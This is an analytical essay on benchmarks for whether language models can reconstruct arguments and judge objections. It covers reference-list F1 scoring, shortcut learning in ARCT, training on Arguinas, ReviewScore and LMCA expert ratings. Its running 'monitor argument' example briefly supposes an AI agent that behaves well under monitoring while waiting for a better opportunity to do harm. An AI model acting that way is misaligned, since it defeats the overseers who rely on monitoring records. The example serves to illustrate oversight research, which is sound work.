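Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, used reference lists. They had a language model extract arguments from encyclopedia articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and discarded about a third of the arguments after expert review. Half of the task is to recover an argument's conclusion from its premises. The other half, which is closer to reconstruction in the usual sense, is to recover the premises from the conclusion and the source passage. Even this half is a weak test of recovering implicit premises, because the model is prompted for premises "based directly on the text".

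A model then judges which of the answers match the reference. *Precision* is the share of the listed premises that match, and *recall* is the share of the reference premises that the model found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × matches / (premises listed + premises in the reference)

Suppose the reference for the monitor argument has three premises:

- A: The monitor read every action for six months and flagged none.
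- B: If the agent were trying to do harm, the monitor would have flagged something.
- C: An agent that isn't trying to do harm can safely have access.

| Model's list | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six premises, including A, B and C | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Three premises, including A and C | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Three premises, including B and C | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

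The first list has every premise, plus three that somebody has to discard. The second leaves out B, which is the crux for many readers, and the third leaves out A, which anyone can read in the text. Some of these lists would be much more useful to a researcher than others, but F1 gives them the same score because it counts a missed crux like any other missed premise. A scorer could give B more weight, but then someone would have to decide which premise is the crux, and reconstruction tests were attractive mainly because they avoided that sort of judgement.

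The score also depends on how the reference divides its premises. A model might list "the monitor read every action" and "it flagged none" separately, along with B and C. If the judge accepts neither half as a match for A, only two of the model's four premises match and its F1 drops to 0.57, although it has found everything in the reference. Kierans and colleagues found the same problem with conclusions. The conclusion in one of their references is that it is wrong to deceive people or break promises, even if nobody suffers or enjoys life less as a result. Models often split this into a claim about deception and a claim about promises, and scored zero.

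Long lists lower the models' scores even more. Each argument has only one reference conclusion, so a model that lists k conclusions, one of them correct, scores 2/(k + 1). Models often listed three to six conclusions, which would score at most 0.50 with three and 0.29 with six. It is therefore unsurprising that all twelve models in the first round had an overall F1 between 0.39 and 0.51.

### What changed the scores

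Kierans and colleagues suspected that their test partly measured format, so they ran follow-up experiments on five newer models. The biggest gain came from telling a model how many premises to find. F1 on the premise questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5, from 0.46 to 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0.52 to 0.68 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.67 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from the models not knowing how many premises to list.

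Working out how many premises an argument has is part of reconstructing it. Anyone who sees two premises in the monitor argument and is told there are three knows that one is missing. A test of skill with implicit premises therefore shouldn't reveal the number, but withholding it means the scores will partly measure a model's verbosity.

The next experiment removed the source passage from the conclusion questions, so models saw only the premises and, in some versions, the name of the theory. This often raised scores and otherwise changed them little. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores rose by 0.13 to 0.27, GPT-5.1's rose from 0.54 to 0.68 in the version that named the theory, and the Claude models' scores changed only slightly. Kierans and colleagues conclude that the models know these famous arguments from their training data, and that the passage sometimes distracts them into listing extra claims.

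They may be right about the training data, but this experiment can't show it, because the models still had the premises. One question's premises are that refusing a machine that guarantees maximum pleasure would be irrational if only pleasure and pain mattered, that refusing it isn't irrational, and that things like friendship and knowledge are valuable in themselves. A person who had never heard of the experience machine could conclude from these that pleasure isn't the only thing of value. Removing the passage from the premise questions would be more informative, since many different arguments can lead to the same conclusion. So would using arguments written after the models were trained. New arguments are also what an alignment researcher would mostly want help with.

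Explaining the task with a paragraph on what counts as an argument also raised the scores of three of the models by 0.07 to 0.11 in the version that named the theory, but it made little difference to Gemini's score.

When Kierans and colleagues took each model's score under the conditions where it did best, all five scores were between 0.65 and 0.68, with only 0.035 between the highest and lowest. This suggests that the original ranking largely reflected how well the default format suited each model. It doesn't prove that the models are equally good, because choosing the best condition after seeing the results also favors lucky runs.

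Their fairer comparison gave every model the same format, which stated the number of premises and explained that both precision and recall counted. The average rose from 0.51 to 0.58, but this time the models' scores weren't close together, and GPT-5.1 led by about 0.09. Kierans and colleagues therefore think that format explains most, but not all, of the differences. Nearly all of GPT-5.1's lead came from the conclusion questions, where it scored 0.73 and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.52. On the premise questions, the five models scored within about 0.07 of one another. The remaining difference is therefore mostly in a skill that has little to do with finding missing premises. All five are frontier models and may be about equally good at recovering premises. Premise scores might vary more with weaker models or harder arguments.

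The judge's mistakes make small differences in score harder to interpret. Its agreement with a human rater was κ ≈ 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, that means agreeing on about 76% of decisions. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many questions, though they still weaken any correlation between the scores and usefulness. A consistent bias towards one model's phrasing would remain however many questions were used. Kierans and colleagues chose their judge by checking it on answers from two models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. They warn that it may be less fair to other models, though they have no direct evidence of this.

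One of those two models, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.50 in the first round, within 0.01 of the leader, at about a fiftieth of the cost per question. In Ryu and colleagues' comparison, it was the least faithful of the prompted models and lost to GAAR about three times out of four. The texts and competitors were different, so the judge may not be the cause of the difference. Still, the two tests support opposite conclusions about whether gpt-oss-120b is good at reconstructing arguments.

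### How word cues once passed for comprehension

Researchers have misread scores on a test of implicit premises before. The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a claim, a reason and two candidates for the unstated premise that connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct premise is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, reported one experiment in which the training questions included copies with the claim negated and the answer swapped. Simple neural networks trained on these did no better than guessing, which the paper presented as a sign that the task "cannot be solved by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases".

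Then BERT, a language model released in 2018, reached 77% in the best of 20 runs, compared with 80% for people without training. Niven and Kao were suspicious of this result in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), because the questions require background knowledge that nobody had given the model. For instance, answering the Google question requires knowing that Google is a search engine and how redirects affect consumer choice.

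They hid the claim and the reason and trained BERT on the two candidate premises alone. With no argument for the premises to fit, BERT should have scored no better than 50%, but it scored 71%. Restoring the reason added four percentage points and restoring the claim added two, which together account for the six-point gap between 71% and BERT's score on the full questions. The most useful clue they found was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two candidates in 64% of the questions. In those questions, the candidate with "not" was correct 61% of the time. Many other words gave smaller clues.

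Niven and Kao then also added such reversed copies to the test questions. In each copy, the wrong premise became the right one. For example, if Google *is* a harmful monopoly even though people can choose not to use it, the missing premise is that all other search engines redirect to Google. The words in the candidates no longer indicated which one was right, and BERT's best score fell to 53%, while its average was 50%.

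Today's models are far more capable than BERT, and a model that has to write its own premises can't just pick the option with "not" in it. But tests with two options are still in use. In *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid*, Ku, Shin and colleagues (2025) had two models debate which of two premises an argument relies on, and reported the best accuracy so far on their benchmark. Ryu and colleagues use the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task itself as one of their measures of critical thinking.

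Niven and Kao's checks would also work on open-ended reconstruction. Kierans and colleagues used the same kind of check when they removed the source passage. Another would be to reverse the conclusion. Suppose the monitor argument had the same evidence but ended "So we still can't safely give this agent access." The missing premise would now be something like "an agent that meant harm could have behaved just as well for six months". A model that supplied the same premise about reliable monitors for both versions would be responding to the topic rather than to the argument.

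### One text, several good reconstructions

A reference list is a fair standard only if a text has one right reconstruction, and trained people often disagree about what it is. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had five annotators look for unstated premises and conclusions in 1,482 tweets about vaccines and immigration. At least three of them worked independently on each tweet. The annotators had training and strict rules, for example that the missing claim had to take a stance on the topic and that the completed argument had to follow a recognisable pattern.

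The annotators' agreement was only 0.52 on Krippendorff's α even on whether anything was missing. This measure works much like κ but allows more than two raters. When they also had to say whether the missing part was a premise or the conclusion, agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 between batches. This variation depended mainly on which annotators were in the team rather than on the tweets.

In one tweet, the writer is outraged that officials used false data to recommend COVID vaccines for children, and says it is all about "socialist control". One annotator added the premise that using false data this way is an outrage and calls for action. Another added the premise that manipulating data while suppressing scientific scrutiny serves an agenda of control. A third thought nothing was missing. The first annotator's reconstruction has two premises and the second's has three, and they share only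 the one about false data. If the first were the reference, a model that reproduced the second word for word would get an F1 of 0.40.

Some of this disagreement is error. The annotators found the work exhausting and said its quality dropped after about two hours. They were expected to annotate 7.5 tweets an hour, which is eight minutes for a text of about 29 words and punctuation marks. Cooper and colleagues' experts needed about as long to rate an objection. Reconstruction tests take little human time only if a model writes the reference, as in Kierans and colleagues' benchmark, and a high score may then reflect agreement with that model's reading.

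Pastor and Oostdijk raised annotator agreement from 0.02 to 0.45 over pilot rounds by requiring annotators to write out every premise and narrowing the range of claims that counted. Stricter rules like these make a test more consistent, but if they exclude unusual readings, they may exclude the one that exposes a flaw.

Readers can also agree about the gap but fill it with different amounts of detail. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, had a model connect the same reason and claim in one, two or three steps. All three versions may be reasonable, but a reference list contains only one of them.

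Expert review doesn't remove the problem. The conclusion of one reference argument in Kierans and colleagues' benchmark is that we must never use other people merely as a means without their consent. Its first two premises are that people have a right not to be used in this way, and that this right forbids using their bodies, labour or talents to benefit others. Together, these premises nearly state the conclusion. The source passage contains what may be a better argument: it seems wrong to kill one person for organs that would save five, it seems permissible to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and the principle in the conclusion explains the difference. A model that gave those three premises would match only the reference's third premise, about what explains the difference, and would score 0.33.

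People who accept alternative readings can give much higher scores than a metric that requires an exact match with a reference. Two annotators gave the program described in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* an average of 2.86 out of 3 for its implicit premises and 2.92 for faithfulness on 42 short textbook arguments. On two public datasets that require an exact match, a simpler version of the program had F1 scores of 60% and 33% just for marking which parts of the text belong to the argument. The public texts were different and some were much longer, so the scoring rule is only part of the reason for the gap. But even on the textbook arguments, where wording didn't have to match exactly, the program lost points for merging sentences that the textbook had split, although both versions meant the same.

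This favours judging each reconstruction on its merits, as Ryu and colleagues do. Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators also found checking someone else's reconstruction considerably easier than writing one. But the judge then has to decide which readings are acceptable, and it won't notice what the model missed if it has the same blind spots.

Another option is to keep the disagreement and score against it. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk trained models to detect whether a tweet leaves part of its argument unstated. Whatever they changed, F1 against the majority verdict did not rise above about 0.67. A model that predicted how the five votes would split did equally well on the majority verdict and was better at predicting where readers would disagree.

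Whole reconstructions could be scored in a similar way. Several people would reconstruct each text, and a model would earn credit for each premise in proportion to how many of them had included it. This would be fairer to unusual but reasonable readings than a single list of premises. But a premise that only one reader in five noticed would earn a fifth of the credit, even if the argument fails at that premise.

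## Experiments that teach or require reconstruction

If reconstruction shares steps with criticism, practising reconstruction should make a model a better critic. Researchers can test this by training a model on reconstructions, then measuring its performance on a different task. Such an experiment doesn't need a fair way to score reconstructions, so it avoids most of the problems with reference lists and judges. Ryu and colleagues ran one using Arguinas, their dataset of GAAR's reconstructions of 3,175 arguments.

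### Seven tests after training

The main experiment used the base versions of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which can continue a text but haven't been trained to follow instructions. Each model first trained on Arguinas to turn an argument into premises and a conclusion. It then trained on examples of one of seven test tasks and was tested on that task. A control model trained only on the task examples.

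In other controls, the first stage used the text of the Arguinas arguments without the reconstructions, or an older reconstruction dataset. The older datasets were AAAC, which contains arguments that a program generated from logical formulas, and EntailmentBank, which is based on question-answering data. A revised version of the paper, with a larger Arguinas dataset, still concludes that models do best on the tests after learning to reconstruct arguments.

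These are the results in per cent from the first version, when Arguinas had 2,850 examples.

| Task | 4B, no first stage | 4B, argument text first | 4B, Arguinas first | 8B, no first stage | 8B, argument text first | 8B, Arguinas first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebisArgQuality20: which of two arguments is better | 39.4 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 37.8 |
| UKPConvArg2: which of two arguments is better | 92.4 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
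| WebisCMV20: would a rebuttal change the writer's mind | 53.8 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 53.3 | 50.6 | 56.7 |
| ArgsNovel: does the conclusion go beyond the premises | 52.0 | 49.9 | 52.5 | 53.1 | 46.4 | 53.4 |
| Argument Reasoning Comprehension: which of two premises is missing | 86.5 | 88.3 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 88.6 | 92.6 |
| LegalArg: is an answer about US civil procedure correct | 47.2 | 48.6 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 57.9 | 62.9 |
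| ReClor: logical reasoning questions from admission exams | 74.1 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 84.5 | 83.7 | 85.4 |

(The scores are accuracies, except that WebisArgQuality20, ArgsNovel and LegalArg use F1 averaged over the possible answers.)

Training on Arguinas first beat direct training in all fourteen comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck. But six of the gains were under one percentage point. The 8B model's 0.3-point gain on ArgsNovel means very little, because that task had only 283 training examples and training on argument text first lowered the score by almost seven points.

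The best evidence that reconstruction itself helped comes from LegalArg, where the two models gained 11.3 and 8.2 points. Argument text alone gave them only 1.4 and 3.2 points, while AAAC and EntailmentBank gave between 6.5 and 8.8. Practice at setting out inferences seems to help a small model decide whether a legal answer is right. But the test has only 98 questions, so a handful of answers can change the score by several points.

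Of the seven, the task in *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) is the closest to finding a flawed crux. The dataset has 6,138 questions, mostly from the GMAT and LSAT, the American admission exams for business and law schools, each with a passage of about 74 words and four options. About 11% of the test questions ask for an assumption that the argument needs, another 11% for something that would weaken it, and 12% for a flaw in its reasoning. In one question about a flaw, the premise is that if the purpose of laws is to make people happy, we have a basis for criticising existing laws. The conclusion is that if this isn't their purpose, we have no basis. The correct option is that the argument treats a sufficient condition as a necessary one.

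The 4B model gained 4.9 points on ReClor from Arguinas's reconstructions, compared with 4.2 from the argument text alone. The 8B model gained one point from the reconstructions and did slightly worse with the argument text alone. So on ReClor, the test closest to crux-finding, the reconstructions added only 0.7 and 1.7 points over the arguments they came from. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the models improved on the questions about assumptions and flaws or on the others. Recognising a flaw among four options is also much easier than finding one in an unannotated essay.

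The effect extends beyond Qwen models. Ryu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on three of the tasks, and it gained 0.8 points on WebisArgQuality20, 5.8 on UKPConvArg2 and 2.5 on ReClor.

Training on Arguinas also reduced the number of examples that models needed for some tasks. A model trained first on Arguinas needed only 10% of the ReClor training questions to do as well as a model trained directly on 25% or 50% of them. This could be useful in conceptual alignment research, where expert-rated examples are scarce and expensive. But the benefit may not carry over, because on WebisCMV20, which depends on persuasiveness as well as logic, the advantage was greatest when there were plenty of examples.

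Alignment researchers would normally use a model that already follows instructions. Ryu and colleagues trained two such models on Arguinas and tested them on the seven tasks without further training on them. Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved on five tasks but fell from 65.4 to 61.8 on LegalArg and very slightly on ReClor. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on six and lost 2.2 points on ArgsNovel.

The paper highlights Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rise from 22.4 to 33.8 on WebisArgQuality20, an increase of 51.3%. But annotators for that dataset, published by Webis (2020), could call two arguments equally good. The test seems to include these ties, because the training and test sets together contain nearly all of the roughly 42,000 judgements. With three possible answers, random guessing would score about 33, so the model rose from below chance to about chance.

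### Fallacies, length and the quality of the examples

To find out which examples produced the gains, Ryu and colleagues trained models on different parts of Arguinas. Models trained on 2,686 arguments without fallacies did better than models trained on an equally large set in which 9.2% had fallacies. Training on arguments of less than 150 words also worked better than training on arguments of more than 290, and arguments with six or fewer premises worked better than those with nine or more. Better reconstructions helped more, which supports the idea that the models learned something from the reconstructions, since the benefit of mere exposure to arguments wouldn't depend on how well someone had reconstructed them.

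These results are a problem for anyone hoping to use such training for alignment research, where arguments are often long and the aim is to find their flaws. Ryu and colleagues attribute the harm to the tests, which contain mostly short arguments without fallacies. If they are right, training helps mainly with arguments that resemble the training examples. Gains on 74-word passages would then be weak evidence that training helps with an argument like Carlsmith's, which takes a long report to set out and whose premises informed people dispute. Training on long arguments might even work best for such texts, despite producing the worst results on these tests.

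The explanation fits ReClor less well than the other tasks. About 15% of ReClor's questions concern flawed arguments. The passage about laws and happiness contains the fallacy of denying the antecedent, one of those GPT-5.2 inserted into the Arguinas arguments.

The way GAAR handles formal fallacies could be another cause. One Arguinas argument concludes that there are no objective moral absolutes, because cultures would disagree widely about morality if there were none, and they do disagree widely. GAAR's reconstruction faithfully leaves the gap in this reasoning open, which gives the model practice in writing down a conclusion that doesn't follow. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, the model has to find the premise that would make a conclusion follow. A reconstruction also doesn't label the gap as a mistake, so the model may not learn that the argument is open to objection.

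Long arguments may have been harmful because they are harder to reconstruct. If their reconstructions contained more errors, they would be poor training for any purpose, including tests with longer arguments, until someone improved them. Ryu and colleagues' explanation implies instead that existing reconstructions of long texts could help with other long texts. The seven tests can't settle which explanation is right, since none of them uses long arguments of the kind that alignment researchers write.

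### Judging a criticism one premise at a time

Reconstruction could also help without any training, if a model judges an argument better once the premises are written out. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) examined this using peer reviews from ICLR, a large AI conference. It defines a reviewer's criticism as "misinformed" if the criticism is wrong about the paper or relies on a false premise. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours on the reviews and found 15.2% of the criticisms misinformed.

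Supporting reasons accompanied 422 of the criticisms. AAR, the engine that GAAR later improved on, reconstructed these criticisms. The students and language models scored the truth of each whole criticism and each of its premises from 1 to 5. The table gives each model's agreement with the students as a weighted κ, which counts large differences in score more heavily than small ones. For the last column, the researchers averaged the premise scores for each criticism, excluding trivial premises.

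| Model | Whole criticism at once | Each premise separately | Premise scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Agreement at least doubled when the models and students judged premises separately. The models also got better at identifying misinformed criticisms when any criticism with at least one false premise counted as misinformed. GPT-5's F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.48.

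However, the human answers changed along with the method. The first column compares the model's overall verdict with the students' overall verdict, while the others compare the model's premise scores with the students' premise scores. The improvement may therefore mean only that questions about single premises have clearer answers, for people as well as models. The design was chosen partly for that reason, because people in a pilot discussion had disagreed about criticisms that mixed true and false premises when they weighted the premises differently. To show that reconstruction makes models better judges, researchers would have to compare both methods with the same human verdict.

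Clearer answers would still be valuable in a field where experts often disagree. But everyone scored premises from the same list, so the experiment can't show who would have noticed a missing premise. The students also skipped the premises of any reconstruction they rated below 4 out of 5 for faithfulness, so the agreement figures cover only arguments that the engine had reconstructed well.

A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a sensible judgement. One premise was that a method for prompting language models uses the phrase "let's do this step by step". All three students who scored it gave it 5 out of 5, but Claude Sonnet 4 gave it 2 because the actual phrase was "let's think step by step". The model understood the method but rejected the premise over a detail that didn't affect the argument.

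Most of the premises in a peer review concern a paper that the judge can consult. Conceptual alignment research has many premises that no document can settle. The closest comparison in *ReviewScore* is with criticisms given without reasons, such as that a paper's findings were "somewhat trivial". Three students scored the truth of that criticism at 3, 4 and 4, while two Claude models both gave it 2. Across eight models, the weighted κ for criticisms of this sort was between 0.02 and 0.18. *ReviewScore* attributes 36% of the disagreements about them to value judgements or missing reasons. Carlsmith gives reasons for claiming that losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe, but whether someone accepts the claim also depends partly on their values. Separating such a premise from the others helps people see what they disagree about, but doesn't necessarily help them agree.

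Reconstruction may also help partly because it makes a model check more carefully. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two models review 165 conference submissions, and found that they caught 12.1% of the verified errors. Adding a one-sentence instruction to verify the work raised this to 22.2%, without any reconstruction. Finding errors in papers is a different task from judging reviews, so this doesn't explain the results above. But anyone who claims that reconstructing an argument improves a model's criticism should compare it with simply telling the model to check.

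### Why learning and prediction are different

Even if learning to reconstruct arguments makes a model better at criticism, its reconstruction score may not predict how good a critic it is, because models also differ in other ways that affect criticism. The score could also predict skill at criticism even if learning reconstruction doesn't improve it, because something else improves both. For example, children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older.

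Ryu and colleagues' Qwen models illustrate the difference. For each model, the table lists the validity of its reconstructions after training on Arguinas and its average score on the seven tasks with and without that training. The averages are crude because they mix accuracy with F1. The validity figures come from the later version of the paper.

| Model | Valid reconstructions | Average without Arguinas | Average with Arguinas | Gain |
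|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 91.7% | 63.6 | 67.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 95.0% | 66.4 | 68.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.3% | 57.1 | 60.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 96.7% | 61.8 | 62.9 | 1.1 |

The two base models had extra training on each task, so it is fairest to compare base models with each other and instruction-following models with each other. In both pairs, reconstruction scores correctly predicted which model had the higher average, but the model with the higher reconstruction score gained less from Arguinas. This holds whether reconstruction is measured by validity or faithfulness.

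Four models are far too few to establish a correlation. The correct choices also don't show that reconstruction scores add anything, because the better reconstructor in each pair was already ahead without Arguinas. General ability would explain that lead. A model that already does well also has less room to improve, which would explain the smaller gains.

Successful training provides some support for prediction because it suggests that reconstruction and the other tasks share a skill. If models differ in that skill, their reconstruction scores should partly predict how well they do the other tasks. But the models that alignment researchers would use may hardly differ in it. Kierans and colleagues found little difference between frontier models at recovering premises, and GPT-5.2 was already nearly as faithful as the engine that produced Arguinas. If strong models all reconstruct arguments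 well enough, differences in their usefulness must come from something else. Training them on Arguinas would probably not help much either.

A correlation between reconstruction scores and usefulness could justify choosing a model by its score, but not training a model to score higher, because the model might learn only what the scorer rewards.

None of the seven tasks is conceptual research. In each, the model only has to select a recorded answer or make a judgement that someone can compare with one. Despite its name, ArgsNovel tests whether the model can recognise when someone else's conclusion goes beyond the premises. No task requires the model to write an objection that an expert would find worth reading.

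## Expert ratings of objections to conceptual arguments

Researchers need expert-rated objections to test whether a model can recognise a good one. Cooper and colleagues collected such ratings in a dataset now called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). Each item contains a position text, an objection to it and at least one expert's ratings of the objection. A model rates the same objection, and its score depends on how closely its ratings agree with the experts'. LMCA is the best available measure of whether a model can find a flawed crux, though the model only has to recognise a successful attack on a crux, not think of one.

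The September 2025 paper describes a dataset of 951 objections to 442 position texts, and almost all the detailed information about the ratings concerns that version. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version from August 2026, with 1,461 objections to 560 texts.

Most of the position texts in the first version came from books, magazines, blogs and online forums. They cover AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Language models wrote about half of the objections. To find difficult ones, the researchers generated a large number with models, rated them with their best automatic judges, and picked many of those the judges disagreed on. They also added some that the judges had rated highly, whether or not those ratings were correct.

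### What the experts rate

Raters give each objection seven scores from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of the objection is true |
| Clarity | How well a reader can pin down its meaning after some effort |
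| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing (0 is best) |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, starting from centrality × strength and adjusting for the rest |

Centrality is similar to the dependence of a conclusion on a premise, but raters express it as a share of the original belief. Suppose someone argues that Z is 75% likely because X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and either would be enough for Z. If X is false, Z is only 50% likely. An objection that denies X has a centrality of about a third, because the drop of 25 percentage points is a third of the original 75%. An objection to a premise the whole argument depends on has a centrality of 1.

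Strength is the share of a convinced reader's belief in the attacked claims that the objection ought to remove. Take a reader who starts out certain of the position, and call centrality c and strength s. After reading the objection, the reader gives the attacked claim a probability of 1 − s. If the claim is true, the conclusion stands. If it is false, only 1 − c of the belief in the conclusion survives. So the reader is left with

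(1 − s) × 1 + s × (1 − c) = 1 − s × c

and the product s × c is the share of belief that the objection destroys. A high product means that the objection hits a premise that matters, and succeeds.

This is nearly the same as finding a flawed crux, except that a crux depends on what a particular reader believes. LMCA's raters instead imagine someone who found the position compelling and hadn't thought of any objections, even when the raters already knew the objection themselves. An objection that every alignment researcher already knows can therefore get full marks, although it would be of no use to them.

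One objection in the dataset concerns approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. The position lists several advantages, including that voters needn't think strategically. In the objection, a voter named Alice likes A and B about equally and hates C. If Alice is sure that C will lose, she should vote only for A, so she does have to think strategically. All four raters found this almost entirely correct, but gave it overall ratings of only 0.27 to 0.35, because it undermines only one of the advantages.

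Two of those raters gave the objection the same overall score, 0.35, but very different scores for centrality and strength. Emery Cooper, who rated most of the dataset, gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Lukas Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products of their scores are 0.34 and 0.32. Cooper and colleagues found ambiguity about how to divide credit between centrality and strength so common that they don't try to settle disagreements about either one separately, and they never score models on either one alone.

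The rubric also distinguishes noticing an implicit premise from refuting it. Raters treat "this assumes X, but X may not be true" as an attack on X, so the objection gets full centrality if the position needs X. But an objection that only points out that a claim is unjustified gets a low strength rating, unless the claim is obviously suspect. For the monitor argument, "this assumes that the monitor would have caught a harmful agent" would be highly central but fairly weak. Adding that a harmful agent might wait for a better opportunity would make it strong. A faithful reconstruction of the argument contains the assumption but not this reason to doubt it.

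An objection that rests on a misreading of the position scores low on centrality. In an example from the rubric, the position is that AI can remember everything and that this makes AI agents *potentially* very dangerous. An objector replies that a perfect memory doesn't *necessarily* make an agent dangerous, and describes a harmless one. This may well refute the claim that perfect memory always makes an agent dangerous, but that claim isn't part of the position, so the objection gets a reasonably high score for strength and a very low one for centrality. A model that reconstructed the position carelessly would probably miss the misreading.

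### Turning agreement into a score

The 2025 paper ranks models mainly by their *weighted pairwise ranking error*. For every pair of objections to the same position, this metric compares the order of the model's overall ratings with the order of the expert's. A pair scores zero if the orders match, the difference between the expert's two ratings if they are reversed, and half that difference if there is a tie. The error is the average score over all pairs for a position, and then over all positions.

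Here are three invented objections to the monitor argument, with invented ratings.

| Objection | Expert | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful agent might wait for a better opportunity, so a clean record proves little. | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| An agent with no bad intentions could still delete the wrong directory. | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Monitors are expensive to run. | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

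Model 1 puts only the first two objections in the wrong order. The penalty is 0.2, so its error is 0.2/3 ≈ 0.07. Model 2 ranks the irrelevant complaint about expense above the point about accidents. The penalty is 0.6, so its error is 0.6/3 = 0.20. Random guessing would give an average error of about 0.27.

Cooper and colleagues chose these weights because an expert's narrow preference matters less and is more likely to be noise. This is sensible, but it makes the score less informative about cruxes. Model 1 ranked an objection to the premise some people would call weakest above an objection to the premise most readers would call the crux, and this barely lowered its score. LMCA is much better at measuring whether a model can tell a real flaw from a non-issue than whether it can tell which of two real flaws matters more.

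Of the 2025 models tested, GPT-5 had the lowest error at 0.080. Claude Opus 4 had an error of 0.099, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Letting a model "think" at length first made little difference and sometimes made the results worse. These figures are now of historical interest, but the paper prints one of Opus 4's errors in full, and it is still instructive.

### Blaming the wrong premise

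The position in question tries to close the is–ought gap, the supposed impossibility of deriving what someone ought to do from purely factual premises. It runs as follows:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to the position, premise 1 is a fact about what someone believes and premise 2 is a fact about whether those beliefs are true. The conclusion follows logically, so the argument derives an "ought" from an "is".

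The argument is already valid, with numbered premises and none missing, so a model could get a perfect reconstruction score by copying it.

One objection in the dataset wrongly faults premise 1 for already containing an "ought". Premise 1 only reports a belief, so someone who thinks there are no moral obligations can accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. But that person can't accept premise 2, since at least one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is about a moral obligation. Another objection makes this point about premise 2. For the argument to work, premise 2 has to include, among other things, the moral claim that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do.

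Three experts rated both objections. The table shows the range of their ratings, along with Opus 4's ratings of the mistaken objection.

| Dimension | Blames premise 1: experts | Blames premise 1: Opus 4 | Blames premise 2: experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00–0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00–0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90–1.00 |
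| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00–0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95–1.00 |

Both objections get full centrality because they deny that the argument bridges the gap, which is its whole purpose. Only one of them gives the right reason.

In its written reasoning, Opus 4 correctly wrote that premise 1 is grammatically a description of what someone believes, which is why the objection fails. But it then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through the content of the belief, and called the objection excellent. It had interpreted the premise well enough to reconstruct it, but misjudged what accepting it commits someone to.

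This item shows that a finished reconstruction doesn't guarantee finding the fault. It can't be used to estimate how often models fail in this way, since it was one of Opus 4's largest mistakes in the dataset. It also doesn't show which premise Opus 4 would have blamed if nobody had suggested premise 1. But Cooper and colleagues consider the mistake fairly typical in that the model reached its verdict without much thought. Putting worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures. That fits with Alharbi's finding that a one-sentence instruction to verify made reviewers catch more errors, and suggests that part of the problem was effort rather than ability.

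### Why the experts disagreed

Expert ratings are only worth predicting if experts roughly agree. To measure agreement, Cooper and colleagues used a second error score that covers all the dimensions. Half of the score is the gap between the two overall ratings, a fifth is the gap between the two products of centrality and strength, and the other dimensions make up the rest. If the expert found an objection too unclear to follow, only clarity and the overall rating count. The table compares ratings from three raters and GPT-5 with Emery Cooper's first ratings.

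| Rater | Objections rated by both | Rater's error | GPT-5's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

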